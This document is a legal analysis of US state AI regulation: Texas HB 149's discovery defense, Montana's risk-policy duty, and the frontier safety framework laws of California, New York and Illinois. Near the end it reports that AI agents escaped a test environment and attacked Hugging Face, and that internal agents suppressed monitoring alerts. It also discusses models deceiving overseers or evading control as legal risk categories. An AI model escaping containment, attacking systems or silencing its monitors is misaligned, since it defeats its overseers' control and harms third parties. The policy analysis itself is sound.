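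The other is ISO/IEC 27566-1:2025, a standard for checking users' ages. It applies to chatbot operators under a separate 2026 law that the same draft rules implement. An operator must estimate its users' ages by a commercially reasonable or generally accepted method, and the draft lists a method that satisfies the ISO standard as generally accepted. But every method must also meet nine conditions, such as being reasonably effective at identifying minors and not relying only on the ages users declare. An operator could therefore conform to the standard and still break the rules, so conformity offers much weaker protection than a safe harbor would.

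Elsewhere, the August draft requires chatbot operators to take technically feasible measures to keep sexual content away from minors, without naming a standard. To decide what is feasible, the department would consider whether others in the industry already use comparable safeguards and whether advances in technology call for a reassessment. This is close to Judge Learned Hand's approach in the tugboat case. It has little risk of lock-in, but a company cannot know in advance exactly what will satisfy the department.

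Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, describes a presumption that is one of the main additions in the October 6 draft. The rules would presume that a system's output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned a particular person, the decision-maker saw it, and the decision was consistent with it. The company could rebut this, for example with evidence that a reviewer independently considered substantial information. This presumption would help the attorney general show that the act applies, whereas the one in the 2024 law would have helped companies that met their duties.

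The rules are very unlikely to refer to the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. Neither the signed act nor the August draft mentions them, and there is no longer a risk program to which they could apply. The act does accept some outside requirements in place of its own, but these come from binding laws. For example, a lender's notice under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act can satisfy the act if it contains the required information.

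### Why the references disappeared

In published accounts of the dispute, critics object to the law's duties rather than to NIST or ISO. The law firm Lathrop GPM reports that businesses criticized the 2024 law's broad risk management obligations and its impact assessments. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* says many in the technology industry also feared the law would make companies avoid Colorado. Taft describes the replacement as the result of several years of negotiation between the industry side and groups that wanted more regulation, especially to protect consumers.

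The simplest explanation for dropping the frameworks is that the duties they had helped define no longer exist. Lawmakers could have kept the affirmative defense on its own, but it would have fit the new act badly, because whether a company sent a notice within 30 days is easy to check and has little to do with how it manages risk. Companies also had a cure period available, so they had little reason to fight for a defense that required them to prove compliance with the AI RMF.

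Safe harbors have a weakness as a way to spread good practice. Companies have a reason to want one only if the underlying duty worries them, and if it worries them enough, they may prefer to get rid of the duty. Colorado businesses largely got rid of theirs. Ohio's defense has lasted longer partly because it protects companies from negligence claims, which judges developed and the legislature would find much harder to abolish.

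Companies in technology, banking and other industries still objected to the draft rules because of the short time for compliance and possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months after the final rules, or a grace period or staged deadlines. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw pointed out that such a statement does not bind future enforcement decisions.

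Crenshaw also argued that the new presumption treats correlation as causation. A trained reviewer might reach the same conclusion as the software for separate reasons, and the company would then have to prove it, which is a real burden for careful companies. But if the attorney general had to prove why a reviewer agreed with the software, a company could avoid the act for most decisions by having an employee approve each one.

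By contrast, the privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called for stronger rules at the time of the October hearing. The new act gives individuals more detailed rights to an explanation than many laws do, but it relies on them to notice a bad decision and challenge it. The old law's risk programs and impact assessments were meant to catch discrimination before it affected anyone. A job applicant who receives an explanation of one rejection may also learn very little about whether the software treats a whole group unfairly.

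### Montana's narrower mandate

Montana still has a law that names both frameworks. SB 212, the Right to Compute Act of 2025, mainly limits regulation. It protects people's right to own and use computing resources and requires state restrictions on that right to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

One section applies when an AI system controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility, such as a power plant. The deployer must develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers the latest version of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognized framework. A plan prepared under federal requirements also satisfies the section, so a deployer that already has one may not need to do anything new.

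The wording is close to that of Colorado's old program duty, but Montana's law requires much less. It does not require impact assessments or consumer notices, and it offers no presumption or defense. The duty to write the policy arises after the company deploys the system, although many of the most useful precautions, such as testing how operators would take back control, should come before deployment.

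Montana's reference to the AI RMF is dynamic, so a new edition will count as soon as NIST publishes it. But even if a new edition set firm limits on AI in power plants, an operator could read them, record its reasons for choosing a different approach, and argue that its policy was still reasonable.

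## Texas's defense for violations a company finds itself

Texas legislators dropped broad duties for AI companies before passing any, while Colorado passed similar duties and later repealed them. According to *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (Driscoll, 2026), Representative Giovanni Capriglione's first bill, filed in December 2024, followed Colorado's model and called for impact assessments and bias testing. After industry objected and the mood in Washington changed, he filed a much smaller bill, HB 149, in March 2025. It passed the Senate 31 to 0 and took effect on January 1, 2026.

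HB 149 still refers to a NIST document in a provision that protects companies that discover their own violations. The provision offers less protection than lawyers often suggest when they describe it as a defense for companies that follow NIST.

### What the act prohibits

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* applies to almost any company that does business in the state, and it covers simple résumé-ranking software as well as chatbots. Its main prohibitions on private companies all depend on intent.

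| Prohibited practice | What the attorney general must show |
|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm, violence or crime | The company developed or deployed the system in a way that "intentionally aims" to do this |
| Impairing constitutional rights | This was the company's "sole intent" for the system |
| Unlawful discrimination against a protected class | The company intended to discriminate; unequal results are not enough by themselves |
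| Producing or distributing child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes | This was the company's "sole intent" |
| Sexual text conversations in which the system poses as a child | The company developed or distributed such a system intentionally |

Suppose a hiring tool rejects far more women than men because of a flaw nobody noticed. Colorado's 2024 law would have required the employer to take reasonable care to prevent this. In Texas, the employer has not violated the act, because it did not intend to discriminate. "Sole intent" is even harder to prove, because a company whose image generator can make illegal deepfakes will usually have lawful purposes for it too.

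Two duties apply even without a harmful purpose. Health care providers must tell patients when they use AI in treatment. Violating the state's older biometric law also violates the act. That law generally requires companies to get consent before capturing people's fingerprints or face scans for commercial purposes. The act also prohibits government bodies from social scoring and some biometric identification.

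### Enforcement, cure and penalties

Only the attorney general can sue under the act. If a court finds a violation and the attorney general recommends further sanctions, a state licensing agency can impose them, including a penalty of up to $100,000 and the loss of a license.

A single consumer complaint through the attorney general's website allows the office to demand information about a system's purpose, training data, performance, known limitations and safeguards. In *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, Ferraro and Saber (2025) give the example of a Texan who complains that a language model censors speech. The attorney general could then demand documents from both the company that built the model and the company that offers it in Texas. They expected many companies to face review under the act but few to be punished.

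The attorney general must notify a company of an alleged violation and wait 60 days before suing. The attorney general cannot sue over the violation if, in that time, the company cures it and sends a written statement that it has done so, documented how, and changed its internal policies where necessary.

Otherwise a court can impose a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one that cannot be cured. A continued violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day. A company that breaks its written promise to the attorney general pays the same penalty as for a curable violation. The penalties do not apply to a system that nobody has deployed.

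The act also gives every company a rebuttable presumption that it "used reasonable care as required under this chapter." The presumption has no conditions, although Driscoll writes that companies earn it by following NIST's framework or by finding violations through testing. It is of little use, because the chapter contains no duty of reasonable care.

### Reading section 552.105(e)

Under Section 552.105(e), a defendant "may not be found liable" in two situations. The first is when another person has used the defendant's system in a prohibited way. This protects a software company whose customer misuses its product, whether or not the company follows any framework.

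The second applies if "the defendant discovers a violation of this chapter through" one of four routes:

- (A) feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred;
- (B) testing, including adversarial testing;
- (C) following guidelines from state agencies; or
- (D) an internal review process, if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework.

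Route D is easier to follow in this order than in the act's, which puts the condition first and "an internal review process" last, after a long reference to NIST. Ferraro and Saber omit that phrase and treat compliance with a framework as an alternative to discovering the violation. Fryc also describes the provision as a defense for companies that comply with a framework.

The statute's grammar does not support reading compliance with a framework as a defense in itself. Each item in the list has to complete the phrase "discovers a violation of this chapter through." A company can discover a violation through an internal review process, and complying with a framework is only the condition for using that route. If compliance were enough, the item's last four words, "an internal review process," would have no effect.

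The rest of the act supports the same reading. When the legislature wanted to reward compliance alone, it said so plainly. For example, a federally insured bank "is considered to be in compliance" with the discrimination section if it follows all banking laws. Representative Capriglione's first draft, also titled *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, likewise placed the framework in the same item as internal review.

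Conforming to a framework therefore counts only when a company discovers a violation through internal review, and even then it is not a defense by itself. The other three routes do not require a framework, whereas Colorado's earlier defense required compliance with one regardless of how the company found the violation. No court has yet interpreted the Texas provision, and a judge could read its awkward drafting more generously, but the narrower reading is much stronger.

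Capriglione's draft protected a company that "discovers and cures" a violation. In April 2025 a House committee rewrote the provision without the word "cures," according to the Texas Legislature's text of the committee version, and the final act kept the change. Under a literal reading, a company that found a violation and did nothing about it could still escape liability. A judge would probably dislike that result but would have trouble restoring a word that legislators had removed.

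The committee also removed the label "affirmative defense," so the act does not state who has to prove what. The burden of proof will probably fall on the company, which holds the evidence about its own reviews.

The act does not require the company to discover the violation before the attorney general does. Its wording might even allow a company to count the attorney general's own notice as feedback from a person who believes a violation has occurred, but courts will almost certainly reject that argument because it would give every defendant a defense.

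A more basic difficulty is that a company usually knows what it intended without an internal review. The defense makes most sense in a large organization where one employee or team breaks the law and another finds out. It also suits duties that do not depend on a harmful purpose. For example, a hospital's annual review might find that some of its clinics never told patients about their AI tools.

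### The NIST document and "substantially complies"

The act names NIST's "Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile," a 2024 companion to the AI RMF. Capriglione's draft had named the AI RMF itself and ISO/IEC 42001. The final act names neither, but both would almost certainly qualify as "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework."

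That alternative matters because NIST wrote the Profile for generative AI, while the act covers nearly all AI. Much of the Profile would be irrelevant to an employer whose software only scores résumés, so that employer would do better to rely on the AI RMF or the ISO standard.

The act refers to the "most recent version" of the Profile, so the standard changes with each new edition. The act gives companies no time to adapt to a new edition, whereas Ohio gives them a year. It also leaves open whether the version that counts is the one in force when the violation happened, when the company found it or when the case reached court. A company unsure which edition applies could try to rely on another recognized framework, as it could if NIST renamed or withdrew the Profile.

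The act does not define "substantially complies." In other areas of law, courts often take substantial compliance to mean meeting a rule's essential requirements despite minor lapses. That test is hard to apply to the Profile, which lists suggested actions without identifying which are essential.

A judge might require the company to have carried out most of the suggested actions relevant to its system, or might accept a written program in which the company considered the Profile's risks and explained why it left some actions out. The second, more lenient reading fits NIST's approach better, but almost any company with a documented program would qualify under it.

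A more useful test would focus on the actions most closely related to the violation. In a discrimination case, the judge could ask whether the company had tested for bias and put someone in charge of acting on the results. The act permits this reading but does not require it.

### A worked example

Suppose a manager at a staffing agency sets the agency's AI screening tool to reject older applicants for five clients, and a court counts this as five violations. The act does not specify how to count violations, and a court might count each rejected applicant instead. Three of the clients are still hiring, so the agency can cure those violations by reconsidering the applicants it rejected. The other two have filled their jobs, and the court decides that those violations cannot be cured. The agency leaves the filter on for 30 days for one of the three clients still hiring, and the court adds daily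 penalties for that violation.

| | Three curable violations | 30 days of continued violation | Two uncurable violations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cure and no defense | $30,000–$36,000 | $60,000–$1,200,000 | $160,000–$400,000 | $250,000–$1,636,000 |
| Timely cure of the three | $0 | $0 | $160,000–$400,000 | $160,000–$400,000 |
| Defense proved for all five | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The agency might also have to pay the state's legal and investigative costs. The daily penalty accounts for most of the maximum, so the agency would save the most money by switching off the filter quickly.

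Once the agency has cured what it can, the defense is worth between $160,000 and $400,000, the penalties for the two uncurable violations. To use route D, the agency would have to show that an internal review found the filters and that the agency substantially complied with a framework. It could claim the same protection without following any framework if a rejected applicant had complained first, or if it had found the filters by testing the tool with invented résumés.

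### Enforcement so far

No one appears to have used the defense, because there have been no known cases in which to use it. Lawyers at Sidley Austin reported in Chambers' *Big Tech, Big Law* (2026), last updated on May 21, that the state had brought no enforcement actions under the act. Driscoll found the same in June. He added that the act's advisory council, which has no power to issue binding guidance, had not issued any guidance at all. Route C was therefore of little use unless other state agencies published guidelines.

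The early lack of lawsuits means little, because the attorney general had until September 1, 2026, to open the complaint page, and the 60-day cure period further delays any lawsuit.

The state has meanwhile pursued technology companies under older laws. In 2024 it settled with Pieces Technology, a health care company that had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000 for its AI. Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion that year over claims that it had used facial recognition without consent. Over a few days in May 2026, Attorney General Ken Paxton sued Netflix, Meta and WhatsApp under the state's main consumer protection law, the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026).

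On October 23 Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while its safeguards failed, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation under the deceptive practices law (Smalley 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). He also wants a court-appointed evaluator to approve OpenAI's new models (Klibanoff 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). That would be a far stricter check than anything in HB 149 or the AI RMF, but a court would first have to order it.

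The suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and helped mass shooters, harms that closely match the first prohibition in HB 149. But under that act Paxton would have to prove that OpenAI intentionally aimed to encourage them. The suit instead alleges misleading claims and a "careless introduction" of the product, and carelessness does not violate HB 149. The older law has lower penalties than HB 149 sets for uncurable violations, but a case under it is easier to prove.

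Enforcement also depends heavily on who is attorney general. Klibanoff notes that Elon Musk, whose company makes the rival chatbot Grok, was funding Paxton's campaign for the US Senate, and that Texas had taken no action against Musk over sexual deepfakes made with Grok. Paxton ran for the Senate instead of seeking another term, so a new attorney general will decide how to enforce the act from January 2027.

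Federal law could limit enforcement too. In a statement filed with the Texas Legislature's bill, Governor Greg Abbott told state agencies to protect their federal funding if Congress barred states from enforcing AI rules. Driscoll thinks HB 149 is less vulnerable to the Justice Department's challenges to state AI laws than Colorado's 2024 law was, because the Texas law does not require companies to test for bias or alter their systems' outputs.

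### How much reason companies have to conform

HB 149 does not require companies to have a risk management program, and it does not make NIST's AI RMF the state's compliance standard. Driscoll's advice to treat the framework as the "concrete starting point" for complying with the act may still be sensible. Because the act's main prohibitions depend on intent, a company without unlawful intent can comply with them without following any framework, and a company that intends to discriminate violates the act however well it follows NIST's.

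The defense adds only a limited incentive to adopt a framework. Companies can already avoid penalties by curing violations within 60 days, and they can use the defense without a framework if they learn of a violation from a complaint or a test. The defense also applies only to suits under HB 149, so it would not help OpenAI against the deceptive practices claims, or an employer against a job applicant's suit under discrimination law. Fryc describes bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont as following Texas's approach, but those bills would protect companies from product liability suits, and the Texas act does not.

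The attorney general's power to demand information gives companies a better reason to use a framework. A company that follows the AI RMF will already have records of each system's purpose, performance and limits. The records of purpose could also help rebut a claim of unlawful intent. But as in the Tennessee minivan case, the records could count against a company that ignored what it found.

A company could also give a framework legal weight by advertising that it follows it. If a company tells Texans that it follows the AI RMF but does not, the attorney general could treat that claim as deceptive, much as the office did with Pieces Technology's claims about accuracy. The state would not need HB 149 to bring such a case, and the company could not use the act's defense.

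## State laws that bind frontier developers to their own safety frameworks

In Texas, a company that misdescribes its AI practices risks a suit for deception, but the state rarely requires specific practices. California, New York and Illinois go further by requiring companies that train the most capable AI models to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. Each company's framework thus gains legal force, while NIST and ISO documents matter only as far as the company incorporates them.

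### Company policies before the laws

AI companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in 2023. Anthropic called its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with a Frontier Safety Framework. These policies describe dangerous abilities that a model might develop, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and the precautions the company would then take. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53*.

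A company that broke its own policy could expect criticism but faced little legal risk. California changed that with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law on September 29, 2025, and took effect on January 1, 2026. The legislature found that publishing a framework was already an industry best practice, but that some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

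### Who and what SB 53 covers

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. It is a "large" one if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

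Only large frontier developers are required to have a framework. Smaller ones must still publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents, but the act's penalties do not apply to them.

The framework has to deal with "catastrophic risk." This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

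- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The AI RMF has no comparable list. But the definition leaves out many harms that worry other lawmakers. If a chatbot harmed hundreds of people one at a time, the harm would not qualify because it would not come from a single incident. The definition also excludes discrimination and a drop in a company's share price.

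The numerical thresholds could quickly become outdated if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, but only the legislature can change those definitions.

### What the framework must contain

A large frontier developer must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects. Four concern a model's testing and release: the thresholds for deciding that an ability could be catastrophic, the precautions taken, the review of both before the company releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, and the use of outside assessors. Another four concern the company's routines: updating the framework, protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, responding to serious incidents,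 and making sure that staff carry all this out. The framework must also cover risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

Finally, the framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, even if it uses few of them. If the framework commits the developer to following ISO/IEC 42001, the duty to comply with the framework makes that commitment enforceable. The standard would then have legal force in California for that one company, and the framework's wording would determine whether later editions also applied.

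SB 53 sets no minimum for any of the ten subjects. For example, a developer must have thresholds but decides where to set them, much as a company following the AI RMF chooses its own risk tolerance. Unlike that company, the developer must publish its choices and can face a penalty for departing from them.

A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can seek it. The same maximum applies to failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, and making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. The act excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for breaking the framework, so an honest mistake could still be a violation. For any company large enough to be subject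 to the penalty, $1 million is less than 0.2% of the previous year's revenue, although penalties for multiple violations can add up.

Most breaches would be hard for outsiders to notice without further information, some of which SB 53 provides. With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Employees who manage these risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate.

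The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. An agency could therefore free a developer from part of its framework by writing conflicting terms into a contract.

### New York's rewrite

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." The amendments replaced most of the original bill with California's text.

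A few differences remain. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten subjects. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will administer the act and can adopt rules to implement it. The office can also consider requiring developers to publish or report more.

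Together these provisions could do more than California's law to prevent vague frameworks. For instance, the office could adopt a rule that a threshold is not described "in detail" unless the developer names the test it uses and the result that would trigger precautions. The office would have more trouble requiring a particular threshold, because the act gives it power over information rather than over how safe a model must be.

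| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, from January 1, 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
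| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and attorney general |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### Illinois's annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Its framework requirements are almost identical to California's, but it also requires an annual audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this a significant new obligation with no equivalent in California or New York.

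The cited version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the auditor to employ or contract with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must let the auditor see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

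The auditor's report has to include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority;
- the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed; and
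- the names of those involved, any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor's signature.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. A developer that fails to have the audit done faces the same penalties as one that breaks its framework. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers commission a trial audit before the audit requirement takes effect.

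The auditor checks whether a developer kept its promises but need not decide whether those promises were adequate. An auditor could therefore report full compliance by a company whose framework allows very large risks. The assessment of internal controls might also reveal that the safety team cannot stop a release, but the act does not require the team to have that power.

The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which stake their reputations on the accounts they approve, and cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen after it signed off on Enron's books. The collapse shows how much an auditor can lose, but that risk did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving the books. State recognition of auditors might help, and California has passed laws to begin recognizing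 them.

Illinois will also accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own if the federal rules are about as strict and require equivalent audits. California and New York allow a similar substitution, but only for incident reporting. In all three states, the federal document can be nonbinding guidance. Once a state designates the guidance and a developer declares that it will use it, failing to meet the guidance violates state law. A voluntary federal document on reporting AI incidents could therefore become binding without new legislation.

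Because the three laws are similar, a large developer will probably write one framework for all of them. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a de facto national standard. New York's requirement for detail could then make the framework that Californians read more detailed too.

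### How a developer can weaken its framework

All three laws require a developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It does not need anyone's approval, and the laws set no test for whether the justification is adequate. A developer can therefore lawfully weaken a commitment, as long as the framework still covers the ten subjects and it follows the revised text.

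Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test every model before release, but then wants to release a model on June 1 without waiting for the test. It would break its framework if it released the model first and amended the framework afterward. If it instead amends the framework on May 31, it appears to have until June 30 to publish the change, four weeks after the release. The attorney general could argue that the published version binds the developer until a new one replaces it, and the statute is unclear on this point. Either way, the developer would have to disclose at release the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

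Anthropic made a much larger change on February 24, 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its RSP. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each one required. If its safeguards fell behind, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models," according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

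If the RSP had been Anthropic's legal framework, this would have been a material change by any sensible reading. Anthropic would have had until March 26 to publish the new text and its reasons, and it would have met that deadline because it published both on the day of the change. Competition from less cautious companies would have been a sufficient justification, because SB 53 does not limit which reasons a developer can give.

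But Wu (2025) reports in *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* that Anthropic had released a document separate from the RSP, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on December 19, 2025, to comply with SB 53. Anthropic argued at the time that the law would ensure that companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly." Two months later, Anthropic (2026) still described the RSP as "voluntary" when it announced version 3.0.

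A developer with two documents can put its more ambitious promises in the one that isn't legally binding. California's attorney general could argue that Anthropic's RSP is binding too, because SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the RSP fits that description. But the act requires a developer to publish "a" framework, which suggests that one is enough. The attorney general would have a stronger case under the ban on misleading statements, which covers everything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic therefore could not safely claim to follow the RSP while ignoring it.

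The laws do not define the "material" changes that a developer must justify, so it is unclear whether some small changes count. In May 2025, before SB 53 became law, Anthropic amended a footnote about which attackers its security had to withstand, which its log of RSP versions lists as a "minor revision." The old text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders. That change might be quite material if a spy agency tried to recruit an employee. Today the developer would first decide whether such a change needed a justification, and the attorney general would have to notice the change to dispute that decision.

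People who follow Anthropic closely disagree about whether version 3.0 was an improvement. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the Anthropic employee who led the revision, argues that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work, and favors the new plan of regular risk reports and more external review. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard any such promise from an AI company as worthless. Both could be right, since a company may have good reasons to abandon a bad rule, but outsiders can't rely much on a rule the company can abandon whenever it has such reasons.

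### Letting developers write the rules

The main argument for this design is that frameworks can change as quickly as the technology. Anthropic revised its RSP at least three times between March 2025 and February 2026, whereas NIST took almost seven years to revise its Privacy Framework once. Anthropic supported SB 53 and praised it for preserving flexibility in how developers carry out their safety measures. Developers also know their models best, and a list of safety tests written into law in 2025 would probably include some that are useless by now.

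The design also makes large developers address the most serious dangers. A company could run a respectable program under the AI RMF that dealt almost entirely with bias and privacy, but SB 53 requires a large developer to explain what it will do about weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape its control.

The objection is that the regulated companies write their own rules, and the penalties give them a reason to write vague ones. One developer might promise four weeks of outside testing before each release, while another promises "appropriate" testing. If both test for two weeks, the first has violated the law but the second probably hasn't. An Illinois auditor would have to report the same result.

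Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, describes SB 53's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. This slightly undersells the law, since honesty about catastrophic risk is valuable and the old policies did not guarantee it, but he is right that the law requires very little.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also concluded that transparency is not enough. In a June 2026 essay quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), he called for qualified third parties to test the most powerful models, and for the government to block or reverse the release of any that fail. None of the three state laws allows that. Four months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause. The proposal can be reconciled with that decision because a binding rule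 would stop Anthropic's competitors as well.

### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project made the first public allegation under the law that a company had broken its own framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The group argued that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving its overseers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

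*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its framework required those safeguards only if a model could also operate independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do so, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment, though it admitted it had no definitive way to measure this ability. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous.

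The dispute shows that what a framework requires may depend on who interprets it. If a developer can settle an ambiguity by explaining later what it meant, it can narrow a promise when that promise becomes inconvenient. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and reading frameworks the same way would give developers a reason to write clearly. SB 53 does not specify which approach courts should take. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no company is known to have paid a penalty under the act.

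California did sue OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a more serious event. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of their escape. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

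The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. SB 53 could still play a role, because the unfair competition law also covers business practices that violate other statutes. But the older laws offer the state stronger remedies. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*), while SB 53's enforcement section offers only a civil penalty. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

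SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack, because a cyberattack that hurts nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage is generally not a "critical safety incident." The exception most likely to apply covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to provoke that behavior. OpenAI later discovered that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, which might fit this exception better if the agents used deception. Incident reports are confidential, so the public's first official information about them will come from an anonymized summary that the Office of Emergency Services must produce annually from January 1, 2027.

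No developer has to undergo an Illinois audit before 2028, but some outside review already happens voluntarily. Anthropic has given a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, "employee-like access" to assess the safety of its systems. The public could learn more about actual danger from this review than from a compliance audit, since METR can examine whether a model is safe as well as whether Anthropic followed its framework. But Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas Illinois law will require the audits.

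## California's SB 813 and other proposed liability shields

California's SB 813 originally offered AI companies protection from injury lawsuits if they passed an outside check. Legislators removed that protection before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026. The law lets the state recognize independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI systems. Companies can choose whether to use an IVO, whereas Illinois will require frontier developers to pay for an annual audit.

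### The shield in the 2025 bill

In March 2025, State Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text of SB 813, a bill on how long occupational therapists keep patient records, with a plan for certifying AI. The attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations," later called IVOs, to certify AI models and applications whose developers took "heightened care" to prevent injuries and property damage.

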